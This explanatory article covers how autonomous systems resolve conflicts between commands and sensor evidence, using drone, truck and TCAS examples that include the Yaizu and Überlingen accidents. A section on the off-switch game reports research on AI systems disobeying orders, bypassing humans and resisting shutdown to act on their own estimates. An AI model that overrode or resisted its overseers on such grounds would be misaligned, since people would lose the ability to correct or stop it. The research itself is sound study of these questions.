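# Precedence rules when commands conflict with sensor evidence in autonomous systems

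## What counts as a conflict between a command and a sensor?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering each step, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car or the control computer of a chemical plant. It acts on two kinds of input. A *command* is a message telling the system to do, or stop doing, something. An *observation* is anything the system takes in about the state of the world, from a radar return to the output of a software tool. The two are usually compatible, but when they would lead to different actions, the system needs a *precedence rule* that determines which input prevails. Designers have to write this rule in advance because the system may have only seconds to act and may have no link to anyone who could decide.

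Suppose a delivery drone arrives over a customer's garden and receives a command to land on a marked spot. The drone's software verifies that the company's dispatcher sent it, which makes it an *authenticated command*. But the drone's camera shows a person standing on the spot. The command depends on a *factual premise*, a claim about the world that must be true for a command to make sense or be safe. Here the unstated premise is that the spot is empty, and the camera image contradicts it. The *arbiter* is whatever applies the precedence rule. On the drone it would be flight software, but in other systems it is a person.

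The arbiter can make two kinds of error. A *missed override* occurs when the system obeys a command that is dangerous in the actual conditions, such as when the drone lands even though the person it detected is real. A *false override* occurs when the system refuses or reverses a correct command, such as when the drone refuses to land because it mistakes a coat on a washing line for a person. Commands and observations can both be wrong, so no rule can be right in every case, and designers have to decide which error they consider worse.

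The case is close to current practice. Amazon says its Prime Air delivery drones scan the ground below with cameras and radar for people, animals and obstacles. If the planned landing spot is not clear, the drone looks for another one nearby. Staff monitor every flight's path, but the onboard navigation system can make the landing decision by itself. The flight plan is in effect a standing command that the sensors may override.

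Detection from camera images can also be wrong. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) project *Safe landing on vertiport* is investigating person detectors for the landing sites of vertical-takeoff aircraft. During flight, the software monitors whether conditions such as the camera angle match the detector's training conditions. When they don't match, a detection, or the lack of one, deserves less weight. A command or observation is *corrupted* if it is wrong for any reason, whether a fault, an honest mistake or an attack.

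Some similar situations are not conflicts in this sense. If the drone cannot verify who sent a command, it can discard the message without consulting its camera. A camera that has gone dark provides no evidence against the command, though a cautious rule may still require the drone to wait. If the person is at the far end of the garden, well clear of the landing spot, landing is consistent with both the command and the observation.

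### Authority and information

The command to land has *authority*, which is its claim on what the drone does. It also carries *information*, because it implies that the marked spot is fit to land on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with an example derived from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops for groceries from his wife's list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. At the checkout, the two lists hold the same items. If the cart had not matched the husband's list, he would have had to change the cart, but if it had not matched the detective's list, the detective would have had to change the list. The authority in a command works like the husband's list, and the information in it works like the detective's. A camera image can therefore refute "the spot is empty" but not "land", because "land" doesn't describe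 anything.

Authority can also create a reason to act, which information cannot do. Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* gives the example of a request to read a draft paper on a dull topic, which creates a reason the other person did not have. Enoch calls this "robust" reason-giving, as opposed to "epistemic" reason-giving, which only informs someone of a reason that already existed. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes in its account of the paper that many people assume commands are robust in this way. On that assumption, the dispatcher's "land here" gives the drone a new reason to land there, while "the lawn is clear" passes on a fact that would hold whether or not anyone reported it. If the dispatcher is wrong about the lawn, the report is worthless, but the dispatcher still has the authority to direct the drone, and the next command may be a good one. A precedence rule therefore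 has to specify how far a mistake in the information weakens the authority, and for how long.

In practice, one person often supplies both reports and commands. California DMV's April 2026 rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define a "remote assistant" as someone outside the vehicle who can give it "information or advice" when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and who can also give it revised goals or tasks. The same assistant may therefore send the car the report "the left lane is open" and the command "take the left lane" over the same link. Ordinary language makes the two easy to confuse. The Stanford entry gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Engineers can reduce the confusion by giving reports and commands separate message formats, but not where the system takes spoken or written instructions in ordinary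 language.

### What a signature proves

Most systems authenticate commands with digital signatures. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiver checks it against a certificate that ties the key to a known sender. If the check succeeds, the message came from a holder of that key and nobody altered it on the way.

A valid signature does not show that a message is true. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) examines networks in which cars broadcast their position, heading and speed to one another, and in which European and American standards require every message to be signed. It states that signatures and certificates "do not provide any guarantees on message correctness", where a correct message is one that reflects the real world. A signed message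 can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the network. A car with a poor satellite fix computes the wrong position, signs it and sends it, and every receiver finds the signature valid because the error was already there when the car signed.

The same limit applies to signed observations. C2PA (2025), a standards body for signed records of where images and videos come from, explains that its credentials establish that a record is well-formed, free from tampering, and from a signer on a list of trusted signers, but not whether the recorded history is "true". A signed photograph of a garden can therefore prove which camera took it without proving that it shows the right garden.

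A command to the drone can have a valid signature and still be mistaken. The dispatcher may have clicked on the neighbor's address, looked at a picture ten minutes old, or believed a caller who lied about the lawn. The drone can use time stamps to reject commands that are too old, but a fresh command may also rest on a false premise.

Authentication supports a command's authority. The Stanford entry gives the case of a bystander who announces a new name for a ship. The ship keeps its old name because the bystander had no standing to change it. A stranger's command fails in the same way, even if the information in it is accurate. Once the drone has confirmed who the sender is and that the sender may give this kind of order, the authority is established, but the drone still needs to check whether the command's premise is true.

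### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict occurs when a command rests on a premise that a sensor contradicts. For example, a pump controller at a waterworks receives a command to fill tank 2 because the tank is nearly empty, but the tank's level gauge reads full. The conflict is about a present fact, so a second gauge or a worker with a flashlight can settle it. The case of the drone over the garden is the same kind of conflict.

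A command can also rest on a true premise and still lead to an unsafe result. For example, a hospital cart might be told to take a load of linen down a ramp, on the premise that nobody is on the ramp. The premise is true, but the cart's sensors register a wet floor and a heavy load, and its software predicts that the cart will hit the doors at the bottom. Here the command conflicts with a forecast based on sensor readings, and a forecast can be wrong even when every reading is right. The doors might open automatically, for instance. The sender may also have known of the risk and accepted it, which a person in charge is sometimes entitled to do. Overriding a command because of a forecast therefore needs more support than overriding one because of a single direct observation, such as that a tank is full.

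In other cases a human's report replaces a sensor reading. Suppose the thermometer in a cold store reads 12°C, but a technician enters 4°C and instructs the controller to use that value, so the controller leaves the compressor off. The technician's figure is an observation, but it comes with a command to disregard the thermometer. This is often the right decision, for example when the technician can see that the thermometer has slipped against a warm pipe. But if the technician is wrong, the error tends to last, because the controller has stopped using the one reading that would have exposed it.

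Finally, the record of an action can conflict with a sensor. For example, an irrigation system's log marks valve 7 as closed at 09:14, but the flow meter behind the valve still registers water. A command then arrives to open an inspection hatch downstream, which is safe only if the valve is shut. The log entry may mean only that the controller sent the closing signal, or the valve may have closed and the flow meter may be stuck. If the valve is open, the hatch command rests on a false premise, like the command to fill the tank. Here, however, the premise came from the system's own log, so asking the sender to confirm will only bring back the same log entry.

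### Faults, mistakes and attacks

Any of these conflicts can have an innocent or a hostile cause. The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which uses "fault" for the cause of any error in a system. It divides faults into natural ones, such as a part wearing out, and human-made ones, which may or may not be malicious. It then divides non-malicious human-made faults into mistakes, where people do something they did not intend, and bad decisions, where people do what they intended but the intention was wrong. A dispatcher who selects the wrong drone from a list has made a mistake. A dispatcher who knows that trees hide the lawn, but orders the landing anyway because gardens are usually empty, has made a bad decision. Engineers ordinarily use "fault" more narrowly, for a broken part or a software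 defect, and call both of the dispatcher's errors "honest mistakes".

An attack differs from the rest because the attacker can take the precedence rule into account. A worn sensor gives bad readings whatever the rule is, but an attacker has a reason to corrupt the camera if it is known to always prevail, or to deceive the dispatcher if the dispatcher is. A rule that works well for accidents may therefore work badly against attacks.

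The arbiter can detect a disagreement between a command and a sensor but can seldom determine whether a fault or an attack caused it. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore classify both faulty and malicious senders in car networks as "misbehaving" and focus on detecting incorrect messages, regardless of intent.

### Permissive and restrictive commands

A *permissive command* is a command to proceed or to lift a protection, such as "land" or "switch off the obstacle check", even though the second does not make the drone move. A *restrictive command* is a command to stop, slow down or do less, such as "abandon the landing". Someone may get hurt if the drone wrongly obeys a command to land, whereas a parcel arrives late if it wrongly obeys a command to abandon the landing.

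Railway signals have long had this asymmetry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Signal control circuits; requirements* requires a US signal to show its most restrictive aspect when a train occupies the track it governs, when a switch there is out of position, or when the signal's control circuit loses power. A dead circuit therefore means stop, and a train may proceed only if the circuit is live and the track is clear. The Federal Railroad Administration's compliance manual, FRA (2012), requires railroads to report within 15 days every "false proceed", a failure that produces a more favorable signal than intended.

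A command that restricts a vehicle can still cause harm. California's rules define an "emergency geofencing message", which directs a driverless car to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. The message restricts where the car may go, but if there is no emergency, it can strand passengers needlessly. An instruction to leave also requires the car to move, and a car with pedestrians around it may be safer standing still. Whether a command counts as restrictive can therefore depend on which of its effects is considered.

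### Safe states

An arbiter that can rely on neither the command nor the observation may be able to put the system in a *safe state*, the condition it falls back to when it cannot continue safely. For driverless cars, this is called a *minimal risk condition*, which California's rules define as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

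A drone has no safe state it can hold in the air, since hovering drains the battery. Amazon uses a procedure called a Safe Contingent Landing for events such as sudden high winds, a cell tower outage or several failures in redundant systems. The drone switches to vertical flight along its planned route and descends slowly while its sensors scan the ground. Reaching a safe state therefore depends on the same cameras and radar that a conflict may have put in doubt. A rail signal, by contrast, needs no sensor to turn red when the power fails. Designers can therefore rely on falling back to a safe state more in some machines than in others.

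### Common-cause failure

A second input can compensate for an untrustworthy one only if the two do not go wrong together. A *common-cause failure* is one cause that makes several supposedly independent channels wrong at once. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes, and warns that a classical reliability model may dangerously underestimate the risk because a shared cause removes the benefit of having spares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also regards digital control systems in nuclear plants as vulnerable to common-cause failure through hidden software design defects, since three identical computers will all contain the same defect. NRC's *Item C-13*, an older entry in the agency's list of safety issues, adds the case of using the same sensors both to run a plant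 and to protect it.

Commands and observations can share a cause this way. Suppose the dispatcher decides where the drone should land by watching video from the drone's own camera. If glare hides the person on the lawn, both the onboard detector and the dispatcher will miss them. Asking the dispatcher to confirm adds only a second opinion based on the same video. The command and the observation agree, but both are wrong, and the precedence rule doesn't apply because there is no conflict.

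## When should evidence outweigh an instruction?

A command to proceed is evidence that the way is clear. An arbiter can treat it like a reading from another instrument, with its own error rate, and weigh it against sensor reports of danger. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that the danger is real. The right action depends on that chance and on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

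### A worked example

Suppose a driverless truck in a freight yard is approaching a crossing. There is a hazard, such as a worker on foot behind a container, on 10% of approaches. The truck's sensor raises an alarm in 99% of hazardous cases and 1% of clear ones. An operator watching from a tower says "clear" in 5% of hazardous cases and 95% of clear ones. This time, the sensor raises an alarm and the operator says "clear".

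In 20,000 such approaches, a hazard is present on 2,000, and the sensor alarms on 1,980 of those. It also alarms on 180 of the 18,000 clear approaches. Based on the alarm alone, the probability of a hazard is therefore 1,980 out of 2,160, or about 92%. The operator then says "clear" in 99 of the 1,980 real hazards and in 171 of the 180 false alarms. Of the 270 approaches with both an alarm and a "clear", 99 have a hazard, or about 37%, so the operator is probably right.

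The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a hazard start at 1 to 9. A sensor alarm is 99 times as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't, so it raises the odds to 11 to 1. An operator's "clear" is 19 times as likely when there is no hazard as when there is one, so it lowers the odds to 11 to 19, which is again a probability of 37%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the sensor's.

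### What each mistake costs

The usual decision rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost weighted by its probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for software that sorts cases into classes. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop. If the chance of a hazard is 37%, proceeding has an expected cost of 370 needless stops, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.63. The two options break even when the chance of a hazard is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

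Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't. For the truck, stopping corresponds to treatment, and the ratio of benefit to harm is 1,000.

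The truck should stop even though the operator is probably right. About 63% of these stops will be false overrides, but the designer accepts them because driving on would be a missed override in the other 37% or so. The truck should drive on after an alarm only if four operators with independent views all say "clear", because three would still leave a risk of 0.16%, which is too high.

The threshold also applies when the operator and the sensor don't conflict. If the sensor is quiet and the operator has not spoken, the chance of a hazard is about 0.11%, which is slightly too high to proceed. If the operator says "clear" and the sensor is out of service, the chance is 0.58%, which is also too high. If the sensor is quiet and the operator says "clear", it falls to about 0.006%, which is low enough. With these numbers, the truck can move only when both channels indicate that the path is clear,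 so either one can stop it.

This calculation leaves out the operator's authority. A designer who thinks disobedience is bad in itself can add a penalty for it to the loss assigned to stopping. The penalty would change the decision here only if it exceeded a third of the loss assigned to a collision.

### Tampering, shared views and dangerous stops

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has forged the operator's message, and that a forged message always says "clear". The truck then receives "clear" in 5.95% of hazards instead of 5%, and the chance of a hazard rises from 37% to about 41%. Suppose instead that the command is genuine but there is a 5% chance that someone has forced the sensor to alarm. False alarms then rise from 1% of clear cases to 5.95%, and the chance of a hazard falls from 37% to about 9%. The alarm was strong evidence because false alarms were rare, so even a modest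 chance of tampering makes it much weaker evidence.

Both results assume that tampering is equally likely whether or not there is a hazard. But an attacker who wants a collision gains nothing by forging a "clear" at an empty crossing. If forgeries still affect 1% of all approaches but occur only when there is a hazard, the chance of a hazard after both an alarm and a "clear" is about 63%.

The weight of the operator's "clear" also depends on what the operator can see. Suppose the operator leaves the tower and watches the video from the truck's own camera, which also drives the alarm. If the operator sees only what the detector has already used, the "clear" adds no evidence, and the chance of a hazard stays at 92%. A person may read an image better than software does, so the true figure probably lies between 37% and 92%. To find it, the designer needs the operator's record in cases where the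 alarm sounded, not the overall record.

A shared camera is more dangerous when it misses the worker. If the sensor detects nothing and the other channel reports "clear", the risk falls to 0.006% with separate views but stays at 0.11%, above the threshold, with one fully shared view. With a shared view, the truck should not move, even though both channels indicate that it may.

So far, we have assumed that stopping does little harm. But on a highway, a truck that stops may be hit from behind, whether or not the obstacle ahead is real. If we rate the harm from stopping at 400, on the scale where a collision is 1,000, the truck should stop only when the chance of a hazard exceeds 40%.

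| What the truck has to go on | Chance of a hazard | In the yard (threshold 0.1%) | On the highway (threshold 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 92% | Stop | Stop |
| Alarm and "clear" | 37% | Stop | Proceed |
| Alarm and "clear", 1% chance of forgery | 41% | Stop | Stop |
| Alarm and "clear", 5% chance of a forced alarm | 9% | Stop | Proceed |
| Alarm and "clear" from a fully shared view | 92% | Stop | Stop |
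| Quiet sensor and "clear" from separate views | 0.006% | Proceed | Proceed |

In the yard, the truck stops after every alarm regardless of doubts about tampering, but on the highway a 1% chance of forgery is enough to reverse the decision.

### The off-switch game

The truck treats its operator as a fallible instrument and makes the decision itself. A more capable machine that reasons this way might also decide whether to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would allow this. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve it or press the off switch. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot is designed to maximize that value but has only a probability distribution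 over it. The human knows the value but cannot specify it for the robot in advance.

If the human is rational and approves exactly the actions that have positive value, waiting for approval lets the good actions through and blocks the bad ones. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the owner will approve 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure the owner wants the hotel, but asking is still worth slightly more than booking outright, 40.5 compared with 40.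 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real people press the wrong button sometimes. For a robot whose belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model gives the advantage of waiting as

σ² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to the true value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess).

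The robot waits when this is positive. It therefore defers more when it is less certain and the human is more reliable. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers can't secure obedience simply by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

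The result assumes that there is only one decision, that asking has no downside, and that the robot already aims at the human's good, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. The model also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. That is rarely true when a command conflicts with a sensor, because the robot usually has readings that the human lacks.

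Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this last assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and can tell whether it suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system is running. The wrong code does little harm on the new system but crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks, the pair earns 1 point on average. If it runs the old-system code at once and asks only about the new-system code, they earn 1.75. So the best policy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also proved that if the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, as when an operator sees only the truck's camera feed, the machine loses nothing by never asking. If the machine's observations add nothing to the human's, it can always defer without loss. Between these extremes, giving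 the human more information can make the machine defer less.

### Following orders or intentions

The off-switch game involves a single approval, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a series of orders. In this model, only the human knows what matters and by how much, but the human sometimes gives an order that does not serve those preferences. A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is a robot that estimates the human's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that best fits that estimate.

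If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot of this second type never does worse on average than the obedient one. It matches blind obedience in every case only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot that always obeys can't correct any of its owner's mistakes, so any gain requires some disobedience. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. More erratic humans eventually gained more from this, but the gains took longer because their orders were poorer evidence. In the paper's example, a driverless car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

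These gains depend on the robot knowing what kinds of things the human cares about. When the simulated robot's model left out some of them, orders that served those concerns looked like mistakes, so the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant concerns, the robot erred toward obedience and still did better than the one that always obeyed. The authors concluded that robots should eventually judge orders for themselves, but that designers should make them "err on the side of obedience" until then.

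### When the machine has the wrong model

Both papers leave room for a machine to disobey because it is wrong about its operator, and Neth shows that a small error can be enough. Suppose the assistant that is 90% sure about the hotel thinks its owner's answer may be misleading because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. If it puts the chance of this above about 1.2%, it expects to do better by booking without asking. This is reasonable if the assistant is right to be so confident, but if its starting beliefs are strange, the same reasoning leads it to ignore a justified refusal. Neth argues that designers wanted the off-switch game to spare them from having to specify human preferences correctly, but they now have to specify the robot's starting beliefs correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

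An ordinary programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10% chance that a robot has a flipped minus sign, which makes it count a serious harm as a benefit. That harm is possible half the time, and the faulty robot then causes a loss of 50 points whatever the human orders. The average loss from these cases is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the robot can score at best. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

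Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to check whether its model of what the human wants is wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and compares those orders with what its model would have led it to do. If they match poorly, it keeps obeying. This helped when the model was missing some of the human's concerns. Carey replies that the check relies on the model it is meant to test. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will record both as the same action, conclude that it predicts the human perfectly, and then choose the bad one.

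A further objection, raised in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that a machine that defers because it is uncertain will have no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from watching people. If it foresees this, it may resist being shut down now so that it can act on its improved estimate later. That would do no harm if the estimate were correct, but people want an off switch in case it is wrong.

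*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* offers a partial defense. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. The post finds that strict deference breaks down when the game has many rounds, when the human makes mistakes or when asking takes effort. But the robots that failed the strict test usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. The post also argues that perfect deference would make a household robot useless, since it would ask before picking up each mug. A robot that asks only when it is unsure would be more useful, provided that it is unsure at the right times, which Carey doubts.

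Other replies make deference independent of the machine's estimate of what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference strictly above the machine's task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Carey's own remedy is a hard-coded shutdown in a module small enough for engineers to verify, which works even if the rest of the program is wrong. In the flipped-sign example, this shutdown turns an expected loss into an expected gain of 0.9. It fails if the robot can bypass the point where the shutdown command takes effect.

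### The case for fixed rules

With a fixed rule, designers do the calculation in advance. In the freight yard, the chance of a hazard after an alarm and a "clear" ranged from 9% to 92%, depending on the assumptions about tampering and cameras. Even the lowest figure is more than 80 times the threshold, so "Stop on any alarm, whatever the operator says" leads to the same action as the full calculation, without needing the estimates. Aviation has the same kind of rule, which requires pilots to follow a collision alarm over a controller's instruction.

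Speed is one reason to prefer such rules. A computer can do the truck's calculation almost instantly, but the calculation is much larger for a machine with many sensors that can fail together. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, and that approximating it is also NP-hard. A person who has only a few seconds to choose between the instruction and the evidence can't do even the truck's calculation.

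Fixed rules are also predictable. An operator who knows that an alarm always stops the truck can plan around it, and a tester can check whether it does. A truck that calculates case by case may obey a command when it estimates the risk at 39% and refuse the same command the next day at 41%, though the operator will see no difference.

The strongest reason is that the probabilities are usually poorly supported by data. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor misses fewer than 1% of hazards, it must detect about 300 in a row, and real hazards are rare. Nobody can measure the chance of forgery from past records if attackers change their methods. Simpler methods can also be less sensitive to errors in a robot's assumptions. Milli and colleagues found that when a robot misjudged how rational a human was, its actions stayed the same if it used a simple estimate of the human's preferences but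 changed if it used the theoretically optimal method.

A fixed rule does almost as well as a case-by-case decision when stopping and proceeding have similar expected losses. On the highway, at a 37% chance of a hazard, the expected loss is 367 for proceeding and 400 for stopping, so a rule that always stops adds only 33. If the sensor is easy to tamper with and the chance of a hazard is only 9%, the expected loss for proceeding is about 89, so the same rule adds about 311. A designer can limit this added loss by writing one rule for the yard and another for the highway, because a truck can detect where it is far more reliably than it can estimate the chance that someone has forged a message.

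## Why do pilots follow the collision alarm and not the controller?

Airline pilots already follow a fixed precedence rule. A controller on the ground keeps aircraft apart by radioing commands to their crews. Each airliner also carries the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft independently of the controller. If the controller orders a descent and the TCAS alarm signals a climb, the crew must climb. International rules have stated this explicitly only since 2003, after a near-collision in Japan and a collision in Germany. In both cases, one crew followed the controller and the other followed the alarm.

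### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers an interrogation signal with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS interrogates every transponder in range. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the collision near Überlingen, explains how the system uses the replies. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. Every second, the computer uses a series of replies to calculate when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart vertically they will be at that point.

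Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* if a dangerously close pass is 48 seconds away. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not maneuver. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb", and the display shows the required rate, normally 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot has five seconds to begin the maneuver. If the gap is still too small, TCAS strengthens the advisory to "increase climb" or "increase descent", at 2,500 feet per minute.

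When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate over the same radio link, so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS avoids making the flight paths cross where it can, so the higher aircraft usually climbs. At Überlingen, a height difference of about 50 feet determined which crew received "climb".

A resolution advisory is therefore a command that a machine derives from its own observations. It contradicts the assumption behind the controller's command that the assigned path is clear. On most aircraft, TCAS cannot carry out the advisory itself, so the pilot decides which command to follow.

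TCAS works independently of ground equipment and of the aircraft's own navigation equipment, so a radar failure on the ground does not affect it. But TCAS and controllers' screens both use the altitudes that transponders report, so a transponder that reports the wrong altitude can make both wrong. Neither receives an altitude from an aircraft whose transponder is off.

### Yaizu, January 31, 2001

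A trainee controller in Tokyo was handling two Japan Airlines flights whose paths crossed near Yaizu. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing to 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet. The trainee and the supervisor had forgotten about the DC-10. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what followed from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

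At 15:54:15 a conflict warning appeared on the controllers' screen, and within four seconds both crews had a traffic advisory. At 15:54:27 the trainee began ordering flight 907, the 747, to descend to 35,000 feet, having confused it with flight 958, the DC-10. The 747's crew read the order back with their own flight number, but neither controller noticed. At 15:54:34 the DC-10's crew received the alarm's instruction to "descend", and one second later the 747's crew received "climb". The Tokyo recording of the 747's reply includes the alarm's synthetic voice in the background, repeating "climb, climb, climb".

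By then the 747's captain had switched off the autopilot and begun reducing thrust. The captain kept descending, and later explained to investigators that the controller could see the whole traffic situation, the descent had already started, and pulling up with so little thrust might stall the aircraft. The DC-10 had also appeared to be flying level, but in fact both aircraft began losing height at 15:54:43.

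The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn and got no answer. At 15:54:55 the supervisor took over and ordered flight 957 to descend, but no flight 957 was in the area. Seven seconds later the supervisor told flight 907 to climb, which finally agreed with the alarm, but the crew did not respond. The two aircraft descended together until 15:55:11, when the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747 dived beneath them. The 747's captain reported a gap of about 10 meters. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) estimates 130 feet, or about 40 meters. The dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. According to the bulletin, the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet when the aircraft passed if its crew had followed the first advisory.

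### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

Seventeen months later, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany at night, on crossing courses. Both were the responsibility of the control center in Zurich, where one controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. The BFU found that management had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

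| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts ordering a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | "Descend, descend"; the pilot responds within about two seconds |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out that TCAS calls for a climb; the instructor in command answers that the controller "is guiding us down" | |
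| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order; the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent" |
| 21:35:13 | Controller reports traffic ahead to the right; it is ahead to the left | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb"; the copilot objects again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

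All 71 people died. As at Yaizu, the controller's order came seven or eight seconds before the contrary TCAS advisory, so the crew had already committed to descending. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft but had never practiced with it in a simulator. The copilot who objected had no official role on the flight, and the instructor was the airline's chief pilot.

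The countries involved disagreed about the blame, and the BFU printed their objections in its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed the advisory, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above, at 36,000. But the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet when the crew received the first "climb" advisory, and the controller's message came 17 seconds later. The message may explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they rejected the advisory. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the orders to the Tupolev on the shared frequency and could have avoided the collision. To do so, they would have had to work out the other crew's intentions within seconds and then disobey their own alarm.

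### What the rules said before 2003

Both crews who descended against the alarm could point to texts that seemed to allow it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common aviation standards, described TCAS in its operating procedures as a system to "assist pilots". ICAO also wrote that nothing in the procedures should stop pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The procedures did not mention a controller's order that contradicts an advisory.

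Other texts were stricter. One of ICAO's technical annexes warned that pilots must avoid maneuvers opposite to an advisory, though the BFU thought few pilots would look for an operating rule there. German guidance, which covered the airspace over Überlingen, gave the same warning. British guidance quoted in the Japanese report told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. American guidance told pilots not to follow a controller's instruction to maneuver against an advisory.

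The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited maneuvers contrary to a TCAS advisory, but it also named the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide told pilots that they must follow TCAS advisories, yet described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident. That conclusion seems fair, because the crew had only seconds to infer that the ban on opposite maneuvers outranked the passages about controllers.

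Clearer wording might not have been enough at Yaizu. The 747's captain had attended a class in 1998 that covered the danger of maneuvering against an advisory to follow a controller's instructions, but the airline's simulator exercises did not include it. Law (2002), who managed the collision-avoidance program at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, adds that the airline's procedures at the time let pilots disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft.

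The Japanese commission adopted its report on July 12, 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, and asked ICAO to explicitly require compliance. The BFU made a similar request that October. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia. Pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) must now "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to maneuver. They must respond at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, must never maneuver in the opposite direction, and must tell the controller as soon as their workload permits. Once told, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

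### Are the reasons for the rule good?

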